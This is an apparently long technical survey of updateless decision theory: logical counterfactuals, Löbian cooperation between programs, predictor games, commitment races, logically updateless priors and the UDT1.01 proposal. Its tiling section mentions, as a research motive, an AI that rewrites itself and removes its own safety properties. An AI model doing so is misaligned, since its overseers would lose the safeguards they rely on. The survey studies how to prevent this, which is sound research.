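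*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that this leads to 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, it seems that the agent would have got 10 by taking action 1. But PA proves that the agent would have got 0.

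The proof starts by supposing that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. PA must then be consistent, since otherwise the payoff would be 0. The agent must also have found a proof that action 1 leads to 10, so PA proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. A consistent PA can't also prove that action 1 leads to 0, so the supposition does not contradict PA. PA together with the supposition therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the combination is inconsistent, so PA refutes the supposition.

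PA has no proof that action 1 leads to anything other than 0, so the conjecture endorses the wrong answer. It also implies that PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1. The agent's choice surely has no such effect on arithmetic. (A version with a limit on the agent's search gives the same result with proofs of both statements. The misleading proof is short, and the other is long because it has to trace the agent's run.)

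The post explains that the proof works backwards, inferring from the action that the agent's search succeeded, although the search causes the action. This is a better diagnosis than saying that the counterfactual is correct relative to what PA can prove, since PA can't prove its own consistency. That limit would only explain why PA had no answer about action 1, but here PA proves a definite one. Pearl's method for causal graphs blocks inferences from an act to its causes by cutting the links between them. The post concludes that logic did not yet have a good equivalent.

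*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to save the conjecture by adding the facts one wants to hold fixed as axioms. In this example, they are that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. These axioms contradict each other, so they prove every sentence, but some proofs are shorter than others. Let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from them. The proposal gives φ the value

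d(not φ) / (d(not φ) + d(φ))

and treats it as a kind of probability. If the shortest proof of "the agent gets 10" has 100 symbols and the shortest proof of its negation has 9,900, the value is 0.99. The proof that the agent gets 10 can be read off the world program, while a proof that it gets 0 has to go through Gödel's theorem, so the method gives the intuitive answer. It also allows for sensible reasoning about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because the contradiction is so far away. But an update to the post reports that this version has a counterexample too.

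*Counterfactual Induction*, a later proposal, keeps the idea of proof length and builds it into a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. It has to generalise probability distributions to describe impossible worlds.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* returns to conditional probability. It argues that an agent's expectations about what would happen under an action should equal its expectations conditional on taking that action, because otherwise someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. The post expresses high hopes that research along these lines will basically solve the problem, including logical counterfactuals, but presents this as a snapshot of work in progress. An agent that accepts the conclusion still needs a positive probability for every action it considers, and a way to keep accidents such as cosmic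 rays from determining what it expects of unlikely actions.

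## Predictors and other agents

The proof-based versions of UDT work well when the agent can easily prove what payoff each action leads to. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev called such problems "fair". Newcomb's problem is fair if Omega predicts by running the agent's code, and so is a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents with identical payoffs. Slepnev had no good account of problems that are even slightly unfair, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs or a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can work out the prediction before it acts.

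Fairness in this sense depends on what the agent can prove, so a problem can be unfair even if nobody in it penalises a particular kind of agent. Soares and Fallenstein expect difficulties whenever other agents search for proofs about what a UDT agent will do, because Peano arithmetic may then be too weak to prove what each policy leads to.

### When the agent can simulate the predictor

The altered Newcomb's problem is called "agent simulates predictor". Drescher described it, and Slepnev gave it a post of its own in May 2011. Omega has much less computing power than the agent and can't run the agent's code, so it reasons about the agent in general terms:

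1. The agent will run Omega's code and find out what Omega predicted.
2. The agent will then treat the contents of the opaque box as a fact that its choice cannot change.
3. Whatever the prediction was, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one.
4. The agent will therefore take both.

Omega leaves the opaque box empty. The agent works this out by simulating Omega, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A person who couldn't simulate Omega might take only the opaque box and get $1 million. Slepnev thought nobody yet fully understood why a human could win here when UDT could not.

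*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes an exact model that uses PA and ZFC. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is stronger than PA and can prove that PA is sound. Omega searches for ZFC proofs, up to length N, about what the agent will do. The agent searches PA proofs of any length, working down from the best payoff as modal UDT does.

Suppose Omega fills the opaque box. Omega's search is finite, so PA can prove that the box is full. PA then proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and the agent takes both. Now suppose Omega leaves the box empty. PA can prove this too, and the best payoff it can prove for any action is the $1,000 for taking both, so the agent again takes both. ZFC has short proofs of all this, so Omega discovers that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty.

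If the two exchange methods, so that Omega searches all PA proofs and the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N, the agent gets the $1,000,000. PA can now prove what the agent's search finds, and ZFC can prove that PA is sound. The agent can therefore quickly prove that it takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does. This implies that taking one box yields $1,000,000, and the agent finds no proof of a better outcome.

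One commenter suggested that the agent might be right to take both boxes in the first version, because its axioms don't imply that Omega's axioms are consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that taking one box yields nothing but not that it yields a million. If the agent had no basis for a view about taking one box, one would expect PA to prove both statements or neither.

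Nesov thought that the problem was badly posed. He argued that a predictor whose output the agent can calculate might as well be a rock with "two boxes" written on it, and that nobody should be surprised if an agent does badly against one. Dai replied thirteen years later that this predictor isn't a rock, because it reaches its conclusion by reasoning about the agent's algorithm. UDT1.1 keeps its prior about coins, but it uses any mathematical fact it has calculated, and Omega can foresee this. Dai seems right, because the same Omega would have reached a different conclusion about an agent that ignored the calculation.

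Slepnev blamed the failure on his agents having no concept of when to stop thinking. A reader asked whether the agent could prove that relying on any very long proof would leave it with only $1,000. Slepnev replied that it could, but that it has no way to act on that conclusion because its program makes it use whatever proofs it finds.

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes choosing a policy before doing most of the thinking. The agent runs logical induction briefly and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy, which specifies how to act on the beliefs it will have after running logical induction for much longer. When the agent chooses, it can't yet calculate Omega's prediction, so it still expects the prediction to depend on its policy. It therefore chooses to take only the opaque box, and Omega, which has enough computing power to predict this, puts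 the million in that box.

The best policy depends on how Omega uses its prediction. If Omega fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take one box, the agent does best to take one box slightly more than 95% of the time, earning nearly $1,000,050 on average. If Omega instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, the agent does best to take one box every time.

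This method assumes that the agent chooses late enough to have sensible beliefs but before it knows the prediction. Demski offers no principle for finding that moment. He calls the method a "dirty trick", though one that solves more problems than any other he knew of.

### Programs that read each other's code

In Newcomb's problem, only Omega makes a prediction that matters. When two programs read each other's source code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, both are predictors, and if each tries to simulate the other, neither finishes.

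In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee independently found a way for programs that can read each other's code to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Their program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it, but it also defects against a version of itself written in another programming language.

In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* (2014), LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if PA proves that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

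It isn't obvious what two FairBots do. If both cooperate, each is responding correctly to the other, and the same seems true if both defect. Slepnev proved in an unpublished draft of 2012 that they cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates", and let □ again mean "PA proves". The proof is short:

1. PA ⊢ □A → B and PA ⊢ □B → A. Both follow from the programs' code.
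2. PA ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B). A proof of both sentences includes a proof of each, so step 1 applies twice.
3. PA ⊢ A and B, by Löb's theorem.

The proof works even if the two programs have different code. They can be written in different programming languages, and can even use different axioms if these have enough in common. A version of FairBot that only checks proofs up to some length also works if the limit is high enough.

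FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect. LaVictoire and colleagues consider this a fault and design PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof requires an extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but exploits unconditional cooperators. They argue that this is less ruthless than it sounds, using the example of someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but people don't feel obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it to their friends.

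These programs come closer than UDT to explaining how agents with different code can cooperate, but their designers chose the outcome in advance. Slepnev said the known solutions for different algorithms, including this kind of cooperation, worked only because they favoured one outcome from the start. He said he had "no foothold at all" when payoffs were unequal.

Löb's theorem lets two programs coordinate on a plan when each is looking for a proof that the other will follow it, but it doesn't determine which plan they look for. Suppose plan X pays the first program 5 and the second 4, while plan Y pays them 4 and 5. If they don't both follow the same plan, each gets 1. The first program follows X if it can prove that the second does, and the second follows Y if it can prove that the first does. Otherwise each takes some third action. The first program never follows Y and the second never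 follows X, so neither finds its proof, and both get 1. They would have succeeded if both had been looking for X or both for Y.

### A few CDT agents among many UDT agents

Programs that read each other's code know whom they are playing. Dai's puzzle is about a large population in which nobody can tell, although everyone knows the proportions. Most of its members follow UDT, a few follow CDT, and randomly chosen pairs play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Let each player get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If 10% of the population follows CDT, the averages are

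| | Against UDT (90%) | Against CDT (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT agent, cooperates | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| CDT agent, defects | 5 | 1 | 4.6 |

The UDT agents would do even worse by defecting. They all reason alike, so if one defects they all do, and everybody gets 1. If c is the share of CDT agents, cooperating gets the UDT agents an average of 3 × (1 − c), which is more than 1 as long as c is below two-thirds.

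This assumes that UDT agents always make the same choice. Suppose instead that another UDT agent matches one's own choice with probability m, whichever choice that is. If 10% of agents use CDT, cooperating is worth 2.7m and defecting is worth 4.6 − 3.6m, so UDT agents cooperate only if m is above about 73%. Dai hopes the choices of agents with quite different code would still be correlated enough, because otherwise the claim that UDT agents cooperate with one another would have little practical importance.

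In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay to become more like a UDT agent. In this population, switching would lower its payoff by 1.9, so it should avoid switching. Dai thinks this removes a major argument for UDT. A UDT minority would have no such advantage, because if only 10% of the population followed UDT, those agents would defect too and everyone would get 1.

If agents with higher payoffs had more offspring, the CDT agents would multiply until they made up two-thirds of the population and cooperation ended. One commenter suggested that UDT agents could discourage people from introducing CDT agents by defecting whenever some are present. Slepnev answered that this wouldn't work if the CDT agents arose through evolution or chance, which don't respond to incentives.

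Slepnev's own explanation was that the game favours small groups. If two groups of different sizes each choose a strategy to maximise their own average payoff, the larger group cooperates, since its members mostly meet one another, and the smaller one defects and does better. On this view, UDT agents get less because they act for a larger group. None of them would want to become selfish, because that would make things worse by their present values.

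Dai objected that UDT agents don't care about one another, and that one would take over another if it could do so without bad consequences for itself. Slepnev suggested that the right decision theory might make agents care about one another. An agent that has just woken up could, before looking at the world or even at its own utility function, commit to cooperating with every other agent that wakes up in the same position. Slepnev admitted he found it hard to say exactly how caring about others differs from reasoning well about them.

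Another reply compares the CDT agent to someone who can get away with cheating, because you always gain when others think their choices are correlated with yours and you know they aren't. This explains the advantage without suggesting that CDT is a wise way to decide, but Dai points out that nobody in the puzzle holds a false belief. The UDT agents know that a tenth of the population will defect, and they still do best by cooperating.

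### Kosoy's bargaining proposal

Kosoy thinks a theory of learning agents can solve the puzzle. An ordinary Bayesian agent has guarantees about how well it will do only if its prior includes a hypothesis that matches the real environment. Kosoy explains on the podcast AXRP (2021) that this is a serious limitation for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Other agents make the problem worse, since they may be as complex as the agent itself.

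In Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of possible environments. The agent judges a policy by its lowest expected utility across the environments in that set. According to AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the benefit is that the agent gets at least the utility it calculated if the real environment is in the set.

In a discussion with Dai in 2023, Kosoy outlined an unpublished extension called infra-Bayesian haggling. Each agent begins with its most optimistic hypothesis and tries to get the best payoff the game allows. When that fails, it gradually lowers its demands. Once a group of agents can guarantee payoffs that satisfy all its members, the group fixes its strategy, and the others continue to lower their demands. Kosoy compares this to modal UDT's search for proofs.

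Kosoy applied the idea to a version of the puzzle with three players. Three haggling agents with the same prior all cooperate, but if their priors differ, one may defect while the other two cooperate. A CDT agent could therefore become a haggling agent that is slow to lower its demands, without ending up worse off. Kosoy first claimed that haggling always leads to an outcome where no agent can do better without another doing worse, but withdrew this during the discussion.

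The result depends on the agents' priors, and Kosoy argues that no theory can avoid this. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash. Any sensible driver will swerve for a rock that is certain to go straight. If an ideal theory gave one definite answer for every game, two drivers who followed it would have to share the gains equally, so the rock would do better against such a driver than another follower would.

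Dai was not convinced. Some of the mathematics was unfinished, and Kosoy's wider theory restricts what agents can value in a way that makes it hard to apply to humans. Dai also asked how an agent should choose its prior and thought an arbitrary choice would be unsatisfying. Kosoy replied that priors are always subjective to some extent and that no prior does best in every possible universe. That is a fair answer about what a theory can guarantee, but an agent about to bargain still has to choose how quickly to lower its demands.

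### Commitment races

A rock does well in Chicken because it can't respond to anything. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Slepnev in which a person gains the same advantage over a UDT agent. The person and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person can't predict what the agent will do but knows that it is very good at predicting people, and so writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. The agent ends up with less money than the person because it is better at prediction.

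The agent could avoid this by deciding, before it works out what the person will write, never to accept less than 5. A person who expected the agent to do this would write 5. But if the person has already settled on 9, both get nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* describes the general danger. Agents gain by committing before they learn what others have done, so they have a reason to commit while they still know very little. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and an agent has to decide how much to think about game theory first.

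Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" shows why waiting to self-modify can be costly. It resembles their earlier case of the investor and the virus, except that the researcher copied the investor's original code earlier and uses that copy to predict how the investor will respond. A CDT investor can still modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, but it sees no causal connection between doing so and what the researcher concludes from the old code. It expects the threat either way, so it would rather remain an agent that pays $100 million than become one that refuses and loses $150 million. It might even pay $49 million to avoid the change. A UDT investor refuses to pay, and the researcher, who can work this out from the original code, never makes the threat.

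An updateless agent has an advantage over agents that respond to whatever it has already decided, but not over another updateless agent. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If commitments take time to verify, both AIs may commit to this demand before either learns of the other's commitment.

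One proposed remedy is a compulsory delay during which commitments aren't yet binding. When the delay ends, each party can confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others have done. The proposal includes the caveat that this could start new races over the final decision.

Another idea is to reward others for doing their part in a fair outcome and to make greedier strategies unprofitable. In the number game, an agent that foresees a 9 could write 1 with a probability just below 5/9 and otherwise write something higher. Demanding 9 is then worth slightly less than $5, so the person would do better to write 5. If the person demands 9 anyway, the agent loses some money by following this policy, but less than it would by always refusing. The policy also requires the players to have similar ideas of what is fair, and *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* finds no convincing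 argument that even superintelligent agents would. Updateless agents with different priors may choose incompatible policies, and each has to decide how much to let its behaviour depend on the others before it knows whether that will help.

*Open-minded updatelessness* addresses commitments that an agent makes before it has thought of every relevant possibility. When the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its prior to include it and uses the revised prior to reconsider its plan. This could save the agent from a commitment it made in ignorance. However, an opponent who expects the agent to reconsider has less reason to give way to the original commitment.

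Recent work on safe Pareto improvements tries to make clashes less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player better off, however they would have played the original. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* explains that the players commit to a new game with the same strategic structure but better payoffs. They don't have to agree on an outcome, or even on how the original game would have gone.

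For example, suppose two parties have a 20% chance of making incompatible demands, which would lead to a fight in which each loses 10. They could agree to settle any clash in a way that makes each lose only 2, while still bargaining as if they would lose 10. This reduces each party's average loss by 1.6. They must commit to bargaining as before, because otherwise the smaller loss might lead them to make larger demands and clash more often. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements of this kind that rely on promises others can check after the game. In the example, the parties still make incompatible demands as often as before, and they still need a way to make their promises credible.

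## Mathematical uncertainty and the cost of computing a policy

UDT1.1 never updates on a coin toss, but it uses every mathematical fact it can prove. As a result, it does badly against a weak predictor in "agent simulates predictor", and it abandons its own plan in counterfactual mugging when a mathematical fact replaces the coin.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Omega now looks up a distant digit of pi, such as the millionth. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been even. The agent can't calculate the digit when it first hears about the game, but it can by the time Omega asks for money. The world program is the same as the earlier one for counterfactual mugging, except that it computes the digit instead of taking the coin flip as a parameter.

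There is therefore only one world program to consider, and its text determines the digit. The agent's uncertainty about the digit comes from its mathematical intuition, M, not from the weights in its prior. As long as M assigns odd and even a probability of 1/2 each, paying gains the agent $4,950 on average, as it does with a coin. Once the agent has proved that the digit is even, M assigns the odd case a probability of zero, and paying only loses $100. The agent then refuses to pay, although it would earlier have been willing to commit to paying.

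A logically updateless agent would pay because it keeps using the probabilities it had before the calculation, just as UDT1.1 keeps using those it had before the toss.

Slepnev gives an argument for this in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). Suppose an AI has to write a program to play the game on its behalf. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. All that matters about the program is whether it pays, so the AI is in effect deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that bets sensibly on digits of pi will write a program that pays. But to that program, the digit may be as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. If the AI is to act as it would want its successor to act, it has to keep caring about worlds it knows are logically impossible.

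Slepnev found this conclusion startling, and one commenter rejected it, leaning towards not paying. The commenter argued that an agent learns from an ordinary observation where it is among the possible worlds, but can learn from a proof which worlds there are. The proof therefore changes the value of the whole policy.

Slepnev had taken the puzzle from a bargaining problem by Dai with higher stakes. In Dai's problem, one AI wants paperclips, another wants staples, and a digit of pi decides which of them chooses what to make. The chooser can make 10^10 of the item it wants or 10^20 of the item the other AI wants. Before they know the digit, both would like to agree that the chooser will make what the other wants, since each then expects half of 10^20 items instead of half of 10^10. An AI that has worked out that it is the chooser no longer has anything to gain from the agreement.

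### What would the agent do if the digit were different?

The game is hard to state precisely. If the digit is odd, Omega has to determine what the agent would do after verifying that it is even, and no correct calculation could verify that. This isn't a problem if the agent simply believes Omega, because Omega can run the agent's code on the message "the digit is even" whether or not the message is true. If the agent checks for itself, Omega could edit the code that calculates the digit so that it returns an even number. This works if the agent has a separate routine for digits of pi, but it is much less clear how to edit a mind so that it concludes that 1 is even.

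Readers of Slepnev's post suggested that Omega compare the lengths of proofs. "If the digit is even, the agent pays" may have a short proof from the agent's code. If the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent does not pay" is also provable, but perhaps only by calculating the digit and using the fact that the "if" part is false. Omega would accept the statement with the shorter proof. A commenter asked why an agent should lose out merely because a digit has a short proof. The answer was that such a digit makes a poor coin, since even a CDT agent would have worked it out before it could commit itself.

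That seems right about easy digits, but it makes the game depend on what is hard to prove. Proof length has also failed as a guide to counterfactuals elsewhere, as in the counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture.

### A prior that includes inconsistent theories

A logically updateless agent needs a prior over mathematical possibilities, including ones with hidden contradictions. Slepnev and Christiano worked on this at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in September 2013. Slepnev (2013) explains in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* that they wanted an agent that pays in the game above but still calculates the digit if someone offers it a straightforward bet.

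The first attempt was to build theories at random. The procedure goes through all possible axioms and adds each one or its negation, checking only that the result has no short proof of a contradiction. Sometimes both choices lead to a short proof of a contradiction, and the procedure cannot continue.

They then tried scoring each theory by its chance of passing a randomly chosen consistency test. On this approach, A counterfactually implies B if the best theories containing both A and B score as high as the best theories containing A. But PA then counterfactually implies both that PA is consistent and that it is inconsistent, because adding either statement to PA produces no contradiction.

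Their third attempt used random proofs. The agent generates proofs in a theory, with shorter ones more likely, and discards the invalid ones. To estimate an action's outcome, it looks only at proofs of "if the agent takes this action, the utility is u" and counts how often each u comes up. This works even in an inconsistent theory, because the frequencies still add up to 1.

Suppose half the proofs come from Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the axiom "the digit is even" and half from PA plus "the digit is odd". One of these theories is inconsistent, but the agent gives weight to both. Paying loses $100 in the even theory and gains $10,000 in the odd theory, so the agent pays.

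This agent would also bet on the digit without calculating it. Slepnev corrected that using Dai's idea of having the agent choose a program to run instead of an action. The agent runs "calculate the digit, then bet on the result" because it wins in both theories, while "bet on even" wins in only one. Slepnev called this design UDT1.5, in case it turned out to be wrong.

UDT1.5 does what its designers wanted in these two problems. Somebody still has to choose the theories and their weights, which represent what the agent's creators did not know when they built it. UDT1.5 also relies on the short proofs about an action being the sensible ones.

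### Beliefs from an early stage of reasoning

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four co-authors published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences without anyone having to choose them. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be true. Fast programs trade these shares while a slower process proves theorems, and the method sets prices so that no such program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the distant digits of pi have no pattern that a fast program can exploit, the price of "the nth digit is 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. Once the slower process proves what a particular digit is, the price for that digit goes to $1 or to zero.

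An early stage of this process could serve as a prior, since it has not yet calculated the digit. But its guarantees concern only the long run. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call the early prior "terrible" because the first prices can be almost anything. A plan that looks best by those prices may be absurd. If the agent waits until the prices are sensible, it may already know the fact it needed to ignore.

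Planning for theorems also differs from planning for observations. An agent that ignores only its observations can leave its later selves a table of responses to follow without further reasoning. The early inductor can't list everything it might prove later, so it has to leave the decision to a program that will have proved far more theorems than it has. It has to choose that program without fully understanding what the program will do.

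Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* addresses the "agent simulates predictor" problem by using an early stage of a logical inductor to choose how the agent will use the later stages. In a counterfactual mugging decided by a digit of pi, the agent pays if it chooses its policy before the inductor has converged on the digit. Demski would have preferred policies with a structure that people can understand, rather than a blind choice among programs.

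Garrabrant also defined a variant that is not given any theorems. *Universal Inductors* describes a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of bits, which together must satisfy the conditions for logical induction. If each bit stands for a mathematical sentence, the agent can condition on theorems only when it wants to use them. This separates the prior from later knowledge more cleanly, but the agent still has to decide which stage of the sequence to use.

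### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that no general method can choose the right stage for every set of beliefs an agent might have. An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can respond better in some situations, but other agents may be able to exploit that dependence.

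Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to fear learning, because it can take in any information and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the trade-off concerns which information the agent should act on. If the agent tries to work this out later, using everything it has learned, its choice depends on the information it might have needed to ignore. If it doesn't use that information, it is relying on its early beliefs again.

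Adding more stages between the early beliefs and the final decision gives some protection against both mistakes, but the agent still has to choose at the earliest stage how to use the next one. Soto's argument is compatible with a rule that works well for the problems an agent is likely to meet. Finding such a rule would require looking at those problems, because no proof could cover every case.

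A commenter proposed that an agent should do as UDT1.1 does and ignore observations but accept the results of calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It does badly in games that use a digit of pi in place of a coin flip, but the commenter doubted that such games would be common, and thought the agent could build a successor to handle them if they were.

Soto's first objection came from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that there is a sharp boundary between truths of logic and truths about the world. The commenter answered that, for a given agent, whatever arrives through its senses is an observation and whatever it works out internally is a calculation. That distinction seems good enough in practice. Soto's second objection is harder to answer. Agents that accept every calculation do well if everyone else does the same, but some may gain by refusing to respond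 to what they could work out, as in a commitment race. Building a successor doesn't avoid this trade-off, because the agent has to choose the design before it has done much thinking. The commenter was willing to lose some value for a simpler theory.

### Counting the policies

Even without uncertainty about mathematics, UDT1.1 requires far too much computation to run. Suppose an agent acts at each of five steps and receives one of two observations between steps. Its policy must specify an action for every possible history of observations, which gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 decision points. If two actions are available at each, there are 2^31 possible policies, or about 2.1 billion.

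| Steps | Decision points | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | 2^31, about 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2^1023, about 9 × 10^307 |

A computer that checked a billion policies a second would take about two seconds to check all the policies for five steps and about 10^299 seconds for ten.

There is no general shortcut for finding the best policy. The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor points out in the post sequence *UDT1.01* (2024) that for any policy, one can invent a world that rewards that policy and punishes every other. An agent that knows nothing about how the world responds to policies therefore can't rule out any policy without checking it.

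Diffractor thinks this explains why work on UDT made so little progress for a decade. The formula for UDT1.1 is short, but applying it requires the probability of each observation after every history under every policy. In the five-step case that takes 31 × 2^31 numbers, or about 67 billion, even if the agent never randomises. An ordinary agent would have to learn these probabilities from experience, but UDT1.1 puts them all in the prior, and nobody has explained how they got there.

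They could not all come from experience either. If any assignment of "true" or "false" to strings of n bits is possible, a learner can infer nothing about some strings from the answers for others. Learning is possible only when the world belongs to a more limited class. "No free lunch" theorems similarly show that no method does well in every environment. One could object that an agent that learns what kind of world it is in is updating. Diffractor replies that this objection only seems convincing while people are vague about what the prior contains.

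### UDT1.01

Diffractor therefore limits the agent to considering locally affine environments. In these, the probability of each next observation changes in proportion to how often the agent takes an action at any given decision point, and the size of the effect doesn't depend on what the agent does elsewhere. In the five-step case, each of the 31 histories needs one number per decision point plus one constant, for a total of 31 × 32 = 992 numbers instead of 67 billion. Many other environments are approximately locally affine for small changes to a known policy, just as a curve looks straight close up.

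These numbers measure influence. If a decision point has an influence of 0.03 on some history, switching the action there changes the probability of what happens next by three percentage points. We can use them to ask whether an updateless agent will stay stuck with foolish plans it made at the start. As a rough guide, the agent acts for its present situation when the prior probability of that situation is larger than its influence on the start. In the strictest version of these environments, the total influence on any one event is limited, because too much would push some probability above 1. This limits how much an early plan can constrain later decisions.

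Even if observations behave in this simple way, utility may not. Diffractor gives the example of an agent that can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if it surprises the monster and 0 if the monster is ready, and the monster is ready with the same probability p that the agent fights. The expected utility is

0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

This is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. The value of fighting depends on how often the agent would fight anyway.

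UDT1.01 does not search through whole policies. It looks for small improvements to the policy it expects to follow:

1. The agent estimates its own policy and how its action here affects events elsewhere.
2. For each available action, it estimates how expected utility would change if it took that action slightly more often.
3. It takes the action with the largest improvement.

With the monster, fighting slightly more often helps if p is below 1/4 and hurts if p is above it. An agent therefore fights if it expects to fight less often than that, and takes the safe reward if it expects to fight more often. An agent that learns to predict itself well ends up fighting about a quarter of the time without needing a random number. This method may settle on a policy that no small change can improve, even though a very different one would be better. Diffractor hopes this will rarely matter when there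 are very many ways to change a policy.

An agent that learns about its influence as it goes along will have different beliefs at different times, and it has to decide which to use. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth post in the sequence, makes this depend on where the effect of the action falls:

| Effect of the action | Beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|
| On its future | Its present beliefs |
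| On its past, as with the driver's decision to rescue the hitchhiker | Those of the past self that expected to be affected |
| On a branch that did not happen, as with Omega's prize | Those of its latest self that did not know which branch it was in |

In the game with the digit of pi, the agent uses the beliefs of its last self that had not calculated the digit. If that self thought odd and even equally likely and expected Omega's prize to depend on its later choice, the prize outweighs the $100 and the agent pays. The agent does not use the beliefs of a self in the other branch, because such a self could not have bound the agent. There may also be no fact about what that self would believe, for instance if the branches differ over a digit of pi.

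These effects all count towards one total, so an old plan is not absolutely binding. An agent that would keep the plan even if one person died as a result might break it to save the world. The calculation also corrects for cases where the earlier self expected its later self to misjudge an action's value.

The correction matters because the argument for delaying decisions has an exception. Thinking longer usually helps because the agent can fit its action to what it has learned. But this assumes that committing to an action now is worth no more than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to that action. The assumption fails if an opponent can see a commitment made now but isn't clever enough to predict a decision made later.

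Diffractor proved that, under certain assumptions, adding a little of UDT1.01 to any way of making decisions is at least as good as adding a little of any other algorithm. The result applies to small changes, and Diffractor was worried by how strong the assumptions were. The agent also needs a source for its estimates of influence. Logical induction was the obvious candidate, but Diffractor could not use it as it was. The fifth post develops a way for an inductor to hold implicit beliefs about a huge number of possibilities and produce them when queried, which helped but was not enough.

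Kosoy's infra-Bayesian agents can reduce the computation further. Their update rule tracks how likely the agent was to reach its present situation and how much utility it expected if it did not, so they don't need a record of exactly how each action affects every other branch. Diffractor uses the same idea to reduce the information needed from roughly the square of the number of decision points to roughly the number itself, but that number still doubles with every step in the example. Grouping similar situations would help, but Diffractor had no principled way to do so.

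### Would an updateless agent keep its own design?

An updateless agent is supposed to have no reason to bind itself or rewrite its decision procedure. Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof of this and set out to supply one. They are interested because an AI that had reason to rewrite itself might remove its own good safety properties. They say a property "tiles" if an agent that has it does not want to change it.

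If utility depends only on outward behaviour, UDT1.1 provably never strictly prefers to modify itself. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, because the agent can plan to act as the modified version would. The two policies are therefore equally good. The assumption is necessary because an agent could otherwise lose utility just for keeping its design.

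Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a UDT1.1 agent chooses everything in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee. A realistic agent has to do new thinking when it reaches a new situation. Demski and colleagues turn to UDT1, which picks one output at a time, and prove that an agent using it also has no reason to modify itself. In this proof, the agent knows that it will follow UDT1 later but doesn't know what it will do.

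This requires several strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response, and the agent must expect no coordination failures like that of Dai's two copies. The agent must also expect its later choice to be as good as the best option available. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

They also consider how an agent with a bad prior could still benefit from learning. In their version of counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $10 after heads and offers $100 after tails. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega tosses it a few times as a demonstration before the toss that counts.

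- **Omega considers only what the agent would do after the demonstration it saw.** If the demonstration suggests that heads has probability h, paying costs 10h on average and gains 100 × (1 − h). The agent should pay if h is below 10/11.
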